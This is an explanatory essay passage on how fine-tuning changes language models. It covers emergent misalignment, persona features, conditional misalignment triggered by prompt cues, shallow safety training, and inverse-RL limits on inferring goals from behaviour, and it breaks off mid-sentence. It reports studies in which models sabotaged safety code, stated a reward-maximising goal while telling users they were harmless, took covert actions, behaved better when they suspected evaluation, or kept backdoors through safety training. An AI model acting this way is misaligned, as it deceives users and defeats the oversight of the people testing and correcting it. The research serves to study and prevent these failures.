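A model can learn something unintended even from examples that don't describe anybody. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model from Google to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answers were always right, so the assistant always confirmed them. The model got better at mathematics but also became more likely to confirm wrong answers, even when it had shown that it could tell they were wrong. This sycophancy spread to other mathematics and, less strongly, to questions about capital cities and medical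 advice. Every example was correct, but the dataset fitted both "confirm right answers" and "confirm what the user says" equally well, and CoinRun's training data was ambiguous in the same way.

In RL, the model writes its own training examples, so a loophole in the grader can add bad examples that nobody selected. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in November 2025, using a model that had learned to cheat on realistic coding tasks. As Evans told Qureshi, the cheating generalised to broader misalignment. When the researchers had the model help with a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. When a user asked about its goals in other tests, the model wrote in its chain of thought that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then told the user that it aimed to be helpful and harmless.

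This experiment is the most worrying for developers because it needs no contrived dataset. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already learned to cheat on coding tests during ordinary training. In the experiment, cheating came with sabotage and deception, so developers may be wrong to treat it as a minor fault they can tolerate for a while.

### Training a character

The leading explanation is that a model learns many characters from pre-training, and fine-tuning changes which one it plays. Evans thinks examples of the assistant behaving badly make a different sort of assistant more likely.

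His argument rests on prior probabilities, and a formula makes it more exact. After training on examples *D*, the probability of a character *c* would be proportional to

*P*(*c*) × *P*(*D* | *c*).

*P*(*c*) is how likely the character was before the examples, and *P*(*D* | *c*) is how likely that character would be to write them. Suppose a helpful assistant puts an unannounced vulnerability in 5% of its programs and a malicious one does so in 80%. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 16, and five examples multiply them by about a million.

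An assistant that is malicious in general would write the same code as one that is malicious only when it writes Python, so only the prior can make one more probable than the other. Evans thinks it favours general malice, because pre-training text would hardly contain somebody who is kind and honest about everything except Python. The formula also fits the control, where the vulnerable code is requested for a lesson. A helpful assistant would write that code too, so those examples barely change the odds that the assistant is malicious.

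A network does not follow this formula exactly. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most of the questions, so it had not completely replaced one character with another. Evans says his group cannot fully explain why training produces the broad change rather than a narrow one.

Evidence from inside the models supports the account. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features that became stronger when they trained a model on bad examples. One of these, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was the most effective at steering the original model towards misalignment. The pre-training documents that activate it most contain quotations from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreaks, it responds most to prompts that try to give the assistant a different persona. After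 a model is trained on insecure code, the feature becomes active on requests that have nothing to do with code. Some of the misaligned models in the study also wrote in their chain of thought that they needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Training on misaligned data strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak characters, and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Steering single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of cases and returned misaligned models almost to their original rates of misbehaviour, so the features are more than a by-product of misalignment. They then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found stories about villains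 and domination. This fits the idea that the characters come from pre-training, though finding such text is weaker evidence than training a model without it would be.

The account does not explain everything. The digit-recognising network has no characters to choose from, so subliminal learning must have another cause. Evans also suspects that reward hacking may involve a drive for reward that is not fully part of the assistant's character.

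### Changing the frame, the mixture or the loss

If the harm comes from the intent that the examples imply, a developer can change what they imply. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts, either asking for the unwanted behaviour or giving an innocent reason for it, and removes the instruction after training. Suppose a model gives a certain insecure program a probability of 1%, and an instruction to write insecure code raises this to 90%. The loss on that example, −log *p*, falls from 4.6 to 0.1, which leaves little for training to change. Because the instruction can account for the behaviour, training pushes the model less towards producing it in general.

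The control with requested code had already suggested this might work. Evans's group tried it, along with mixing in good data and corrective training afterwards. The models looked almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but prompts resembling the original training often brought the misalignment back.

Mixing in good examples has had uneven results. According to Betley and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's experiments, emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code, and a small amount of later training on good examples greatly reduced it. Baines and colleagues, however, changed their dispatcher's motive with only 2% of its examples. They measured a choice within one task rather than general hostility, so the two results don't establish a single safe proportion.

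Azarbal and colleagues compared mixing with six other methods. They trained Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and tried to confine the bad behaviour to medicine, as a stand-in for training that is useful in one setting and harmful elsewhere. For protection they used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Simply mixing these into the training data did not help, and general alignment fell slightly. Giving them extra weight helped, but the model then learned the medical task less well.

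A divergence penalty made better use of the same examples. It trains on

task loss + λ × KL,

where KL is the same measure of drift from the original model as in RLHF, taken here on the good examples. A likely reason for the advantage is that ordinary training rewards the model for reproducing 300 particular answers, which it can memorise. The penalty asks it to preserve the probabilities it gave to all the alternatives as well. DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers did about as well as the penalty. Every method still gave up some of the task to preserve alignment.

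The divergence penalty also looked promising for the sycophantic mathematics model, where the good examples showed an assistant correcting mistakes about capital cities. Gradient projection, which removes from each update the part that points along the updates for the good examples, did best. But results varied widely across six training runs, so the ranking is uncertain. The subject of the good examples also mattered, since the researchers needed examples about common divisors to stop the model confirming wrong answers about them.

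So a developer has to know roughly where the failure will appear before choosing the examples that prevent it. Azarbal and colleagues also say that anyone who inspected their two datasets would have noticed the fault. A subtler fault might leave the developer with no idea which good examples to add.

### Reading a dataset through the model

Human labels do not fully determine even the reward model trained on them. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a small open reward model trained on 160,800 preference pairs that Anthropic had published. In 26% of the pairs, the model still scored the answer people had rejected higher after training. In 8% of the pairs, it had agreed with people before this training and disagreed afterwards. Some of this disagreement is due to the labels. Another AI agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both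 before and after training, but in only 34% of those it got wrong both times.

One way to connect data with behaviour is to ask what would have happened without a particular example. Influence functions estimate this without retraining the model. Giving an example *z* a small extra weight ε in training changes any measured quantity *f*, such as the probability of a certain answer, by approximately

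−ε ∇*f* · *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*).

Here ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on that example, ∇*f* is the gradient of the quantity, and *H* is a matrix that describes how the total loss curves around the trained weights. *H* has an entry for every pair of weights, so researchers have to approximate it for a language model. The method needs a trained model and a behaviour to explain, so it can help developers find the source of a known fault but not predict which faults to expect.

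In the Goodfire study *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what a model would learn from a dataset. They used Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used in training the OLMo models. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not DPO. Then they ran both responses in each pair through the model and recorded which autoencoder features were active.

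Single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so the researchers grouped features that tend to be active together. They also sorted the response pairs into topics according to which feature groups appeared in either response, ignoring which response people had preferred. For each pair and each group of features, they calculated

*u* is the share of response pairs in the group whose chosen response has the feature, minus the share whose rejected response has it.

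For each topic and group, the prediction is

Δ = average *u* inside the topic − average *u* outside it.

Suppose the group represents refusal and the topic is requests for dangerous information disguised as fiction. If the average *u* is −0.3 inside the topic and +0.1 elsewhere, then Δ is −0.4, and training on the data teaches the model to refuse such requests less. Subtracting the outside average corrects for features that appear more often in chosen responses everywhere, for instance because those responses are longer. The researchers kept only effects with the same sign in both halves of the data. An AI then labelled the groups, and people looked through the examples behind them.

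Next, they trained the model with DPO, sampled its responses before and after, and compared the actual changes in the features with the predicted ones. The predictions had an *R*² of 0.9, so they accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed. A second version, which started from the kind of prompt and predicted how responses to it would change, had an *R*² of 0.58. Some of those kinds of prompt make up only about 0.1% of the data, or about 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model much.

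An *R*² of 0.9 is impressive for a prediction made before training, but the same autoencoder supplied both the predictions and the measurements, so both would miss any change it has no feature for. The researchers also sampled responses to prompts from Dolci, whereas emergent misalignment appears on questions unlike the training data. They chose a realistic dataset over the narrow ones that produce emergent misalignment, so we don't know whether the method would have predicted it. Subliminal learning could be even harder to detect, since putting the numbers in a model's prompt did not pass on the preference.

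Within those limits, the method found lessons that Dolci's makers probably did not intend. In some pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Standard tests confirmed that the model refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. Ai2, whose open training materials Goodfire used, says that the work traced this loss of safety to individual preference examples. In other pairs, the preferred response praised users who asked nonsensical questions about physics, although general tests of sycophancy had shown almost no change.

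Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a cluster of requests for stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred responses described the scene in detail and the rejected ones were refusals. After DPO, the model readily wrote such stories. Developers would be unlikely to think of testing for this behavior. The dataset is public, so people outside Goodfire can check the examples.

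Knowing about a lesson does not always make it possible to prevent it. Bhalla and colleagues tried four interventions. They filtered the data, used inoculation prompts, steered activations during training, or subtracted a score for the unwanted concept from the reward:

*r*′(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − λ*s*(*x*, *y*).

As a check, they first deliberately added faults to the training data. When they put goblins into 5% of the examples, the trained model mentioned goblins in about half its responses to a set of unrelated test questions. The interventions largely eliminated these mentions.

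The real faults were harder to fix. Subtracting a score worked best for restoring refusals, with fairly consistent gains across four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement on refusals, and the researchers dropped it. When they tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds often declined too, because the tools had captured style in general.

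Faults tied to particular prompts were the hardest to correct. The best intervention reduced them on average, but the only statistically reliable reduction was a partial one, in invented web links in answers about sensitive subjects. After the researchers removed examples of questionable fan fiction from Dolci's preference data, DPO still made the model somewhat more inclined to write it. They later found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the supervised fine-tuning data, which the model had learned from before DPO began.

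## Whether fine-tuning changes a model's aims or only where they show

A model already has tendencies from earlier stages when preference training begins, as Dolci's fan fiction showed. A developer who dislikes one of them usually trains the model further and tests it again. If the tendency no longer appears, fine-tuning may have replaced what drives the model, or it may have left the tendency in place and added a mechanism that controls when it appears.

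A model should do well on tests that resemble its training whether fine-tuning replaced the old tendency or only gated it, so such tests can't show which happened. If fine-tuning replaced the tendency, the improvement should extend to unfamiliar situations and last through later training, and whatever produced the old behaviour inside the network should have changed. If fine-tuning only gated it, whatever produced the old behaviour should still be in the network, and that behaviour should return in some circumstances, perhaps when a prompt resembles the data the model learned it from. Fine-tuning could also replace one tendency and gate another in the same model.

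### Old machinery that the model seldom uses

The first detailed measurements supported gating. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained a small network to count the occurrences of a given letter in a string. In one version, 99.9% of the questions were about the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned the network to count *b* on strings with exactly one more *b* than *a*. The network could get every answer right by counting *a* and adding one, and it apparently learned to do this, because it did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. A probe could still read the number of *a*s from its activations. When fine-tuning used small weight adjustments, the researchers traced the change to between 5 and 15 neurons. They call such an addition a "wrapper" around an ability the network already had.

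Networks did not always learn a wrapper. A network pre-trained on many questions about *b* learned to count *b* without relying on the shortcut, provided the shortcut sometimes failed during fine-tuning. The researchers also took models that write simple stories and fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. The activations kept nearly all their information about twists after small weight adjustments and much of it after larger ones.

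These results concern abilities, and an ability that survives fine-tuning is weak evidence that an aim has survived. A person who gives up burglary still knows how to pick a lock, and a model may need to recognise a twist to avoid writing one.

Toxic language is closer to a tendency. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied it in GPT-2 medium, an early language model. In each layer of this model, a block of neurons reads the activations *x* and adds to them the sum

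*m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + …, where *mᵢ* = *g*(*kᵢ* · *x*).

Each term comes from one neuron. The weights *kᵢ* determine which activations switch the neuron on, and the fixed function *g* turns the match into a strength *mᵢ*. The neuron then adds the direction *vᵢ*, which makes some words more likely and others less.

Lee and colleagues picked out the 128 neurons whose *vᵢ* best matched a toxicity probe. Several of them promote swear words and insults. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. Its toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the weights *kᵢ* and *vᵢ* of the toxic neurons hardly changed. Small changes throughout the network had shifted *x*, so the toxic neurons switched on less strongly, though the model could still write insults.

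This explanation turned out to be incomplete. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested it on the same model and three larger ones using activation patching. When they set only the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activations, they reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons of this type. Depending on the model, 52% to 58% of them came to contribute less to toxicity and the others more, but toxicity fell overall. DPO had also increased the activation of neurons that push away from toxic language, so it did more than bypass the toxic ones.

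Both studies found that fine-tuning barely changed the weights, but this is only weak evidence that it gates the model's aims rather than changing them. DPO's loss discourages large changes, and tiny changes to hundreds of millions of weights can have a large combined effect. In GPT-2, such changes cut the toxicity score by more than half.

### Refusals that start strongly

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in a reply safety training makes a difference. They took harmful answers to 330 requests and measured, at each token, how far a safety-trained model's next-token probabilities had moved from its base model's, using the same divergence as in RLHF. In versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with about 7 billion parameters, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so safety training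 had mostly changed how a reply begins. The chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Much of the effect of safety training comes from those opening words. The base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers began its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%.

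Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to how safety training works. The refusals people write as training examples don't start by helping. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never goes on to produce harmful text for the grader to penalise. When the researchers added examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, the change extended further into the reply. Fine-tuning can therefore affect more than the start of a reply if the training data require it.

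A model's activations may also contain information that doesn't show in its output. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting, partway through a reply, the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The later the marker was inserted, the more clearly the activations at that marker separated harmful replies from harmless ones. The model had the information it needed to stop, even where its next-word predictions had hardly changed.

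Researchers still treat shallow safety training as the usual case. *ShallowDefend* (2026), for example, cites Qi and colleagues for this view and presents a defence in which the model assesses a request before deciding how to respond. The differences between this model and one without the safety training are spread across that assessment. Qi and colleagues measured Llama 2 and the first Gemma models, which did not reason in writing before they answered, so their measurements may not apply to models that do.

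### Similar scores with different internals

The internal effect of fine-tuning also depends on the method. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six preference methods to three open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They used DPO, the RL methods PPO and GRPO, and KTO, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad. They also used SimPO and ORPO, which omit DPO's comparison with the original model.

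The researchers trained a probe at each layer to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. KTO and GRPO made the distinction easier to read from the activations, while PPO and SimPO made little difference. DPO and ORPO made it harder to read in two of the three models. They also used crosscoders, a kind of sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, to compare features before and after training. Most features remained after training with each method, but DPO tended to change the directions that represent them and ORPO tended to weaken them.

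Scores on a general chat test usually did not reflect these differences. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, scored 6.33 out of 10 before fine-tuning, 6.45 after DPO and 6.31 after KTO, although the two methods had opposite effects on the probe. ORPO was an exception and reduced the score to 2.12. The same method could also have different effects in different models, so Lee and colleagues' account of DPO in GPT-2 may not apply to newer models or other methods.

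Sinha and colleagues describe their evidence as diagnostic rather than causal. A probe can find information that the model never uses, and they did not intervene on the components to check. The models had also already been instruction-trained. The study shows that similar behaviour can come with different internal changes, but not which of those changes, if any, is a change of aims.

### Fixes that work until a cue appears

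A more direct test of gating is to look for conditions that bring the old behaviour back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) did this for the fixes that Evans's group tried against emergent misalignment: mixing in good examples, training on good examples afterwards, and changing the training prompts to make the bad behaviour seem acceptable. They asked each model the same open questions with and without a cue that resembled the bad data. The cue was a request to format the answer as a Python string for most of the insecure-code models, and a remark about preparing class materials for models trained on insecure code that users had requested for a lesson.

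| Model and training | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good chats | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good chats | Close to 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for a lesson | Close to 0% | 7.1% |

GPT-4o looked aligned without the cue even when 90% of its training examples were insecure code. With the cue, training on a mixture that was only 5% insecure code still produced some misaligned answers. OpenAI's finding that emergent misalignment needs at least 75% bad examples may therefore apply only to misalignment that appears without a cue. Requested insecure code had seemed harmless in the original experiments, but the last row qualifies that result. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect in that row, with a rate of 0.3%.

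The cue can also be an ordinary topic. In another mixture, 20% of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. GPT-4o fine-tuned on this mixture gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The misaligned behaviour was as broad as in ordinary emergent misalignment.

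Inoculation prompting produced the least predictable cues. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on personal tastes that together matched Hitler's, adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without this instruction, models from most training runs almost never claimed to be Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so in 31% of answers. With the instruction, the inoculated models claimed to be Hitler in nearly all their answers. They also did so in many answers when told never to adopt unexpected characters, although the results varied widely between training runs.

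Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training can reduce its loss either by shifting the model's behaviour in general or by teaching the model to behave differently when certain features are present. The fixes removed most of the general shift but left some of the conditional behaviour. If one prompt in 100 contained a cue and the model misbehaved on a quarter of those prompts, it would misbehave in one answer out of 400, and a test without the cue would not detect this. Developers who do not know which training examples were bad are unlikely to guess the cue.

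Something similar happened in a more realistic setting, Anthropic's experiment with a model that had learned to reward hack. Dubiński and colleagues report that safety training on chats removed the misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

The fixes are still useful. After later training on 10,000 good chats, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the cue, a small fraction of the rate in the mixed models. Two other changes helped when the researchers inoculated models while training them to answer trivia questions wrongly. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own responses, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the original instruction, compared with 21.6% when it trained on another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Keeping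 only the formatting of the reasoning lowered it to 6.3%, so the reasoning itself explains only part of the gain.

Anthropic's RL experiment used both the model's own outputs and written reasoning, which may help explain why inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% there. But Dubiński and colleagues used only small-scale supervised fine-tuning, and they leave open whether full RL would prevent conditional misalignment.

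Their results are the best evidence for gating, but fine-tuning also produced the broad misalignment in the first place, so it can change more than a model's surface behavior. The experiments cast doubt on whether a second round of training fully reverses the effects of the first.

### Training against covert actions

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI stress-tested deliberative alignment on more capable models. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written principles that prohibit covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training and covered more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. If fine-tuning replaces a model's aims, it should produce large improvements like these on unfamiliar tests.

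However, the models often wrote in their chains of thought that they were probably being evaluated. The researchers found causal evidence that covert actions became less common when this awareness was higher and more common when it was lower. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. If it did, training had partly taught the models to behave well when they thought they were being tested.

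The models could already recognise tests before this training, so test awareness explains the fall in rates only if training made them notice tests more often or respond to them more strongly. In another experiment, the researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and then applied deliberative alignment. The model largely stopped pursuing the goal, but the researchers still found misbehaviour when they searched further.

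### If the aims belong to a character

Gating seems to imply that a model's older tendencies are its real aims and that fine-tuning hides them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) instead proposes that the model learns many characters in pre-training, as in the leading explanation of emergent misalignment, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a user talks to something like a character in a story that the model is writing. Anthropic's summary, *persona selection model*, describes human-like behaviour as the default result of this process rather than something developers must work to instil.

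On this account, the other characters may remain available, as gating predicts, but their aims are no more the model's own than the Assistant's are. If the aims belong to the character, then choosing an honest character instead of a dishonest one is a real change of aims. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend reasoning about the Assistant's psychology and adding good AI role models to the training data. Tice and colleagues' experiment with stories about well-behaved AIs supports the second recommendation, though OpenAI found much weaker effects in more realistic tests.

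The essay *are we aligning the model or just its mask* points out that we don't yet know how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. If the Assistant explains nearly all of the behaviour, improving it is most of the work of aligning the model. If something else also drives the model, such as the desire for reward that Evans suspects, choosing a better character may leave that drive in place.

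Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that a model can also have "conditional personas", which change with cues in the prompt. If so, a developer needs to know which persona appears in each context. A developer who knows that the Assistant is honest in ordinary chats still wouldn't know which persona would run a company's software or respond to somebody on a fishing trip.

If fine-tuning replaces a model's aims, the improvements should also last. Kutasov and colleagues' gains from training on Claude's constitution survived later RL, although that RL rewarded similar behaviour. But behaviour that appears only under certain conditions can last too. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment, led by Evan Hubinger, in which researchers trained models to behave maliciously when they saw a trigger. The behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, RL and training against attacks. A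 lasting improvement therefore doesn't show whether fine-tuning changed the model's aims or only the conditions in which they appear.

Whether a perfect gate would change a model's aims depends on how a goal is defined. It would if goals are defined by behaviour, because the old aim would no longer predict anything the model did. If goals are defined by internal representations, the old aim could still be there, and only evidence from inside the network could show it. The gates in these experiments were imperfect, so the difference matters in practice. A developer who relied on ordinary tests would have approved several of the models in the table.

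### How far the experiments carry over

Much of this evidence comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw so they can study it or test fixes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason to be careful with such results. The study examined 33 model organisms based on seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Training had either taught them false facts or taught them to give bad advice, prefer cats, or keep a word secret in a guessing game.

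The researchers gave each fine-tuned model and its original version 10,000 unrelated web texts. At each of the first five positions, they calculated the average difference in activations,

*δ* = average of (*h* after fine-tuning − *h* before),

where *h* is the list of activations in the middle layer. They then translated *δ* into the words it most strongly suggested. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks" and "investments", although the web texts had no connection with finance. Steering the model with *δ* made its text resemble the training data.

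An AI agent with access to these clues identified the general subject of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models. It was over 30 times better at identifying specific details. This helps anyone auditing a narrowly trained model, but the same tool might fail on a commercial one.

The traces probably come from overfitting to something all the training examples share. When the researchers removed *δ* from the activations, the models did worse on their training data and better on unrelated text. Mixing pre-training text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, though the models sometimes had more trouble learning what was intended. The researchers warn that narrow fine-tuning may be a poor stand-in for the broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

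This caution also applies to the older evidence for gating. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on single tasks, and Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 on one kind of preference. The small additions they found may partly reflect how narrow that training was. Dubiński and colleagues' mixed datasets are less open to this objection because they contain many unrelated good examples. Models trained on those mixtures showed almost no misalignment on ordinary tests, but it returned when the cue was present.

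## Whether behaviour alone can show what a model optimises for

Dubiński and colleagues could bring back their models' misalignment because they knew which cue to try. A tester without that knowledge could only ask more questions in more settings and hope to find the cue. It is unclear whether any amount of such testing would establish what a model optimises for.

Researchers have studied a cleaner version of this problem since the 1990s as inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary RL starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy, which is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation. Inverse RL tries to infer the reward function from the policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Even when the whole policy is known, a great many reward functions fit it. One is a reward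 of zero for everything, which makes every policy optimal because none earns more than any other.

### Many rewards for one policy

Suppose a robot starts in a hall, walks through a kitchen and delivers a parcel to an office, where its task ends. It discounts later rewards by a factor γ = 0.9 per step. The obvious guess is that the robot gets 10 for entering the office and nothing for any other move (reward A). At the start, the delivery is then worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the 10 comes one step later.

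Now give each place *s* a number Φ(*s*), with zero for the place where the task ends, and add to the reward for each move from *s* to *s*′ the term

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

If Φ is 20 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall and the office, the result is reward B.

| Move | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to kitchen | 0 | 18 |
| Kitchen to office | 10 | −10 |
| Staying in the kitchen | 0 | −2 |
| Kitchen back to hall | 0 | −20 |

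Under reward B, the delivery is still worth 18 − 0.9 × 10 = 9 and waiting in the kitchen forever is still worth 18 − 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0, the same as under reward A, even though reward B looks as if it favours kitchens and penalises deliveries. The added terms cancel along any route, because each move adds a discounted Φ for the place it reaches and the next move subtracts the same amount, leaving only −Φ(start). All routes from the same starting place therefore change in value by the same amount, so the best route stays the best.

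Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that changes of this kind preserve the optimal policy. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves it, but any other change might not, depending on the environment.

An employer who cares only about deliveries has no reason to prefer a robot with reward A to one with reward B. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) generalise this observation into a criterion in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let *f*(*R*) be the evidence that a reward function *R* would produce, and let *g*(*R*) be what someone wants to infer from that evidence, such as how the agent should act. The evidence is sufficient if any two reward functions with the same *f* also have the same *g*.

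Some ambiguities fail this criterion. Skalse and colleagues point out that the reward for a move that is impossible in a given environment can take any value without affecting behaviour there. Suppose the kitchen has a storeroom whose door stayed locked during testing, and reward C is reward A plus 1,000 for entering the storeroom. Robots with rewards A and C act identically until somebody unlocks the door. The coin agent's problem likewise showed only after somebody moved the coin.

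*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that observing an agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can resolve the ambiguity about what that reward is. The result assumes that the agent sometimes takes worse actions but takes better ones more often, so the frequency of each action indicates how much better one is than another. This is a reason to test a model in varied environments rather than repeat the same test. However, the observer has to know how the agent turns rewards into actions, and nobody knows that about a language model.

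### Goals and ways of pursuing them

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a machine could infer people's preferences from their behaviour without that knowledge. The mathematics applies equally to people observing a machine. They describe an agent as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy π = *p*(*R*) and has to infer both *p* and *R* from it. The delivery robot's policy fits at least four combinations of planner and reward function.

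| What the robot wants | How it chooses its moves |
|---|---|
| To deliver the parcel | It picks the best plan for what it wants |
| Not to deliver the parcel | It picks the worst plan for what it wants |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed routine |
| To make exactly the moves it makes | It takes the move it likes best now, without looking ahead |

The robot that wants the opposite has the reward function −*R* and a planner −*p* that treats every reward function as its negative, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Its policy is therefore (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), the same as that of a robot with planner *p* and reward function *R*. Unlocking the storeroom would not show which account is right, because both predict the same actions in every room.

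Choosing the simplest account does not reliably pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Two minus signs turn the sensible account into its opposite, so the two are about equally simple. The fixed routine and the robot that likes each of its moves are among the simplest accounts, because they require little more than a description of the policy. These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the preferred answer is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal support, that the account people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify every bias in the agent's planning.

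Acting on a wrong guess about an agent's reward function can lead to large losses. Without assumptions about the planner, any policy an observer adopts on the agent's behalf could lose at least half as much as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that fits the evidence.

People judge one another's aims every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Developers can make similar assumptions about a model. They know that training rewarded it for succeeding at tasks, which seems a good reason to dismiss the idea that it is a planner that always picks the worst plan. But this reason comes from knowing how the model was made rather than from observing its behaviour.

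The differences matter when somebody improves the robot's planning. If its goal is to deliver parcels, it will deliver them better. If its goal is the opposite and its planner has been picking the worst plan, fixing the planner will make it stop delivering. If it only follows a routine, nothing will change. Developers regularly train their models further to make them more capable, so it matters to them which account is true.

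### A driving test for robots

With strong enough assumptions, verification can be very short. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for the equivalent of a driving test, a few questions that separate aligned robots from misaligned ones. They call a robot with policy π aligned if, from every state *s*,

*V*\*(*s*) − *V*^π(*s*) ≤ ε.

Here *V*^π is the value of the robot's policy and *V*\* is the value of the best possible policy, both measured by the human's reward function. Exact alignment means ε = 0. The robot's reward function may differ from the human's, as long as every policy that is optimal for the robot is also optimal for the human.

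Brown and colleagues assume that the robot acts optimally for a reward of the form *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + …, where the human and the robot both know the features φ and only the weights are in doubt. Suppose the features are parcels delivered and vases broken, and the human wants deliveries but would rather go without one than lose a vase. The tester first asks whether the robot prefers a safe delivery to doing nothing. If so, *w*₁ > 0. The tester then asks whether it prefers doing nothing to a delivery that breaks a vase. If so, *w*₁ + *w*₂ < 0, so *w*₂ must be negative. Any robot of this kind that answers yes to both will deliver safely when it can and wait when the only route would break a vase, whatever its exact weights, so the tester needs only these two questions.

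Brown and colleagues prove that efficient exact tests exist when the tester can ask about the robot's weights, rewards or values, or about its preferences between courses of action. Exact verification is impossible if the tester can only ask which action the robot would take. According to their initial theory, however, a tester who designs the test environments could verify alignment across an infinite family of environments by observing the robot's policy in just two.

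Language models don't meet these assumptions. Nobody has a complete list of the features a model might optimise for, and a model might not act optimally for any reward. The tester also needs the model's answers to match its behaviour, but Baines and colleagues' dispatcher gave answers that didn't match what it did.

### Three thousand tests without a failure

Without a known form for the goal, developers have to estimate from samples. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time somebody uses it, and that uses are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, testers can rule out any *p* that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The largest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

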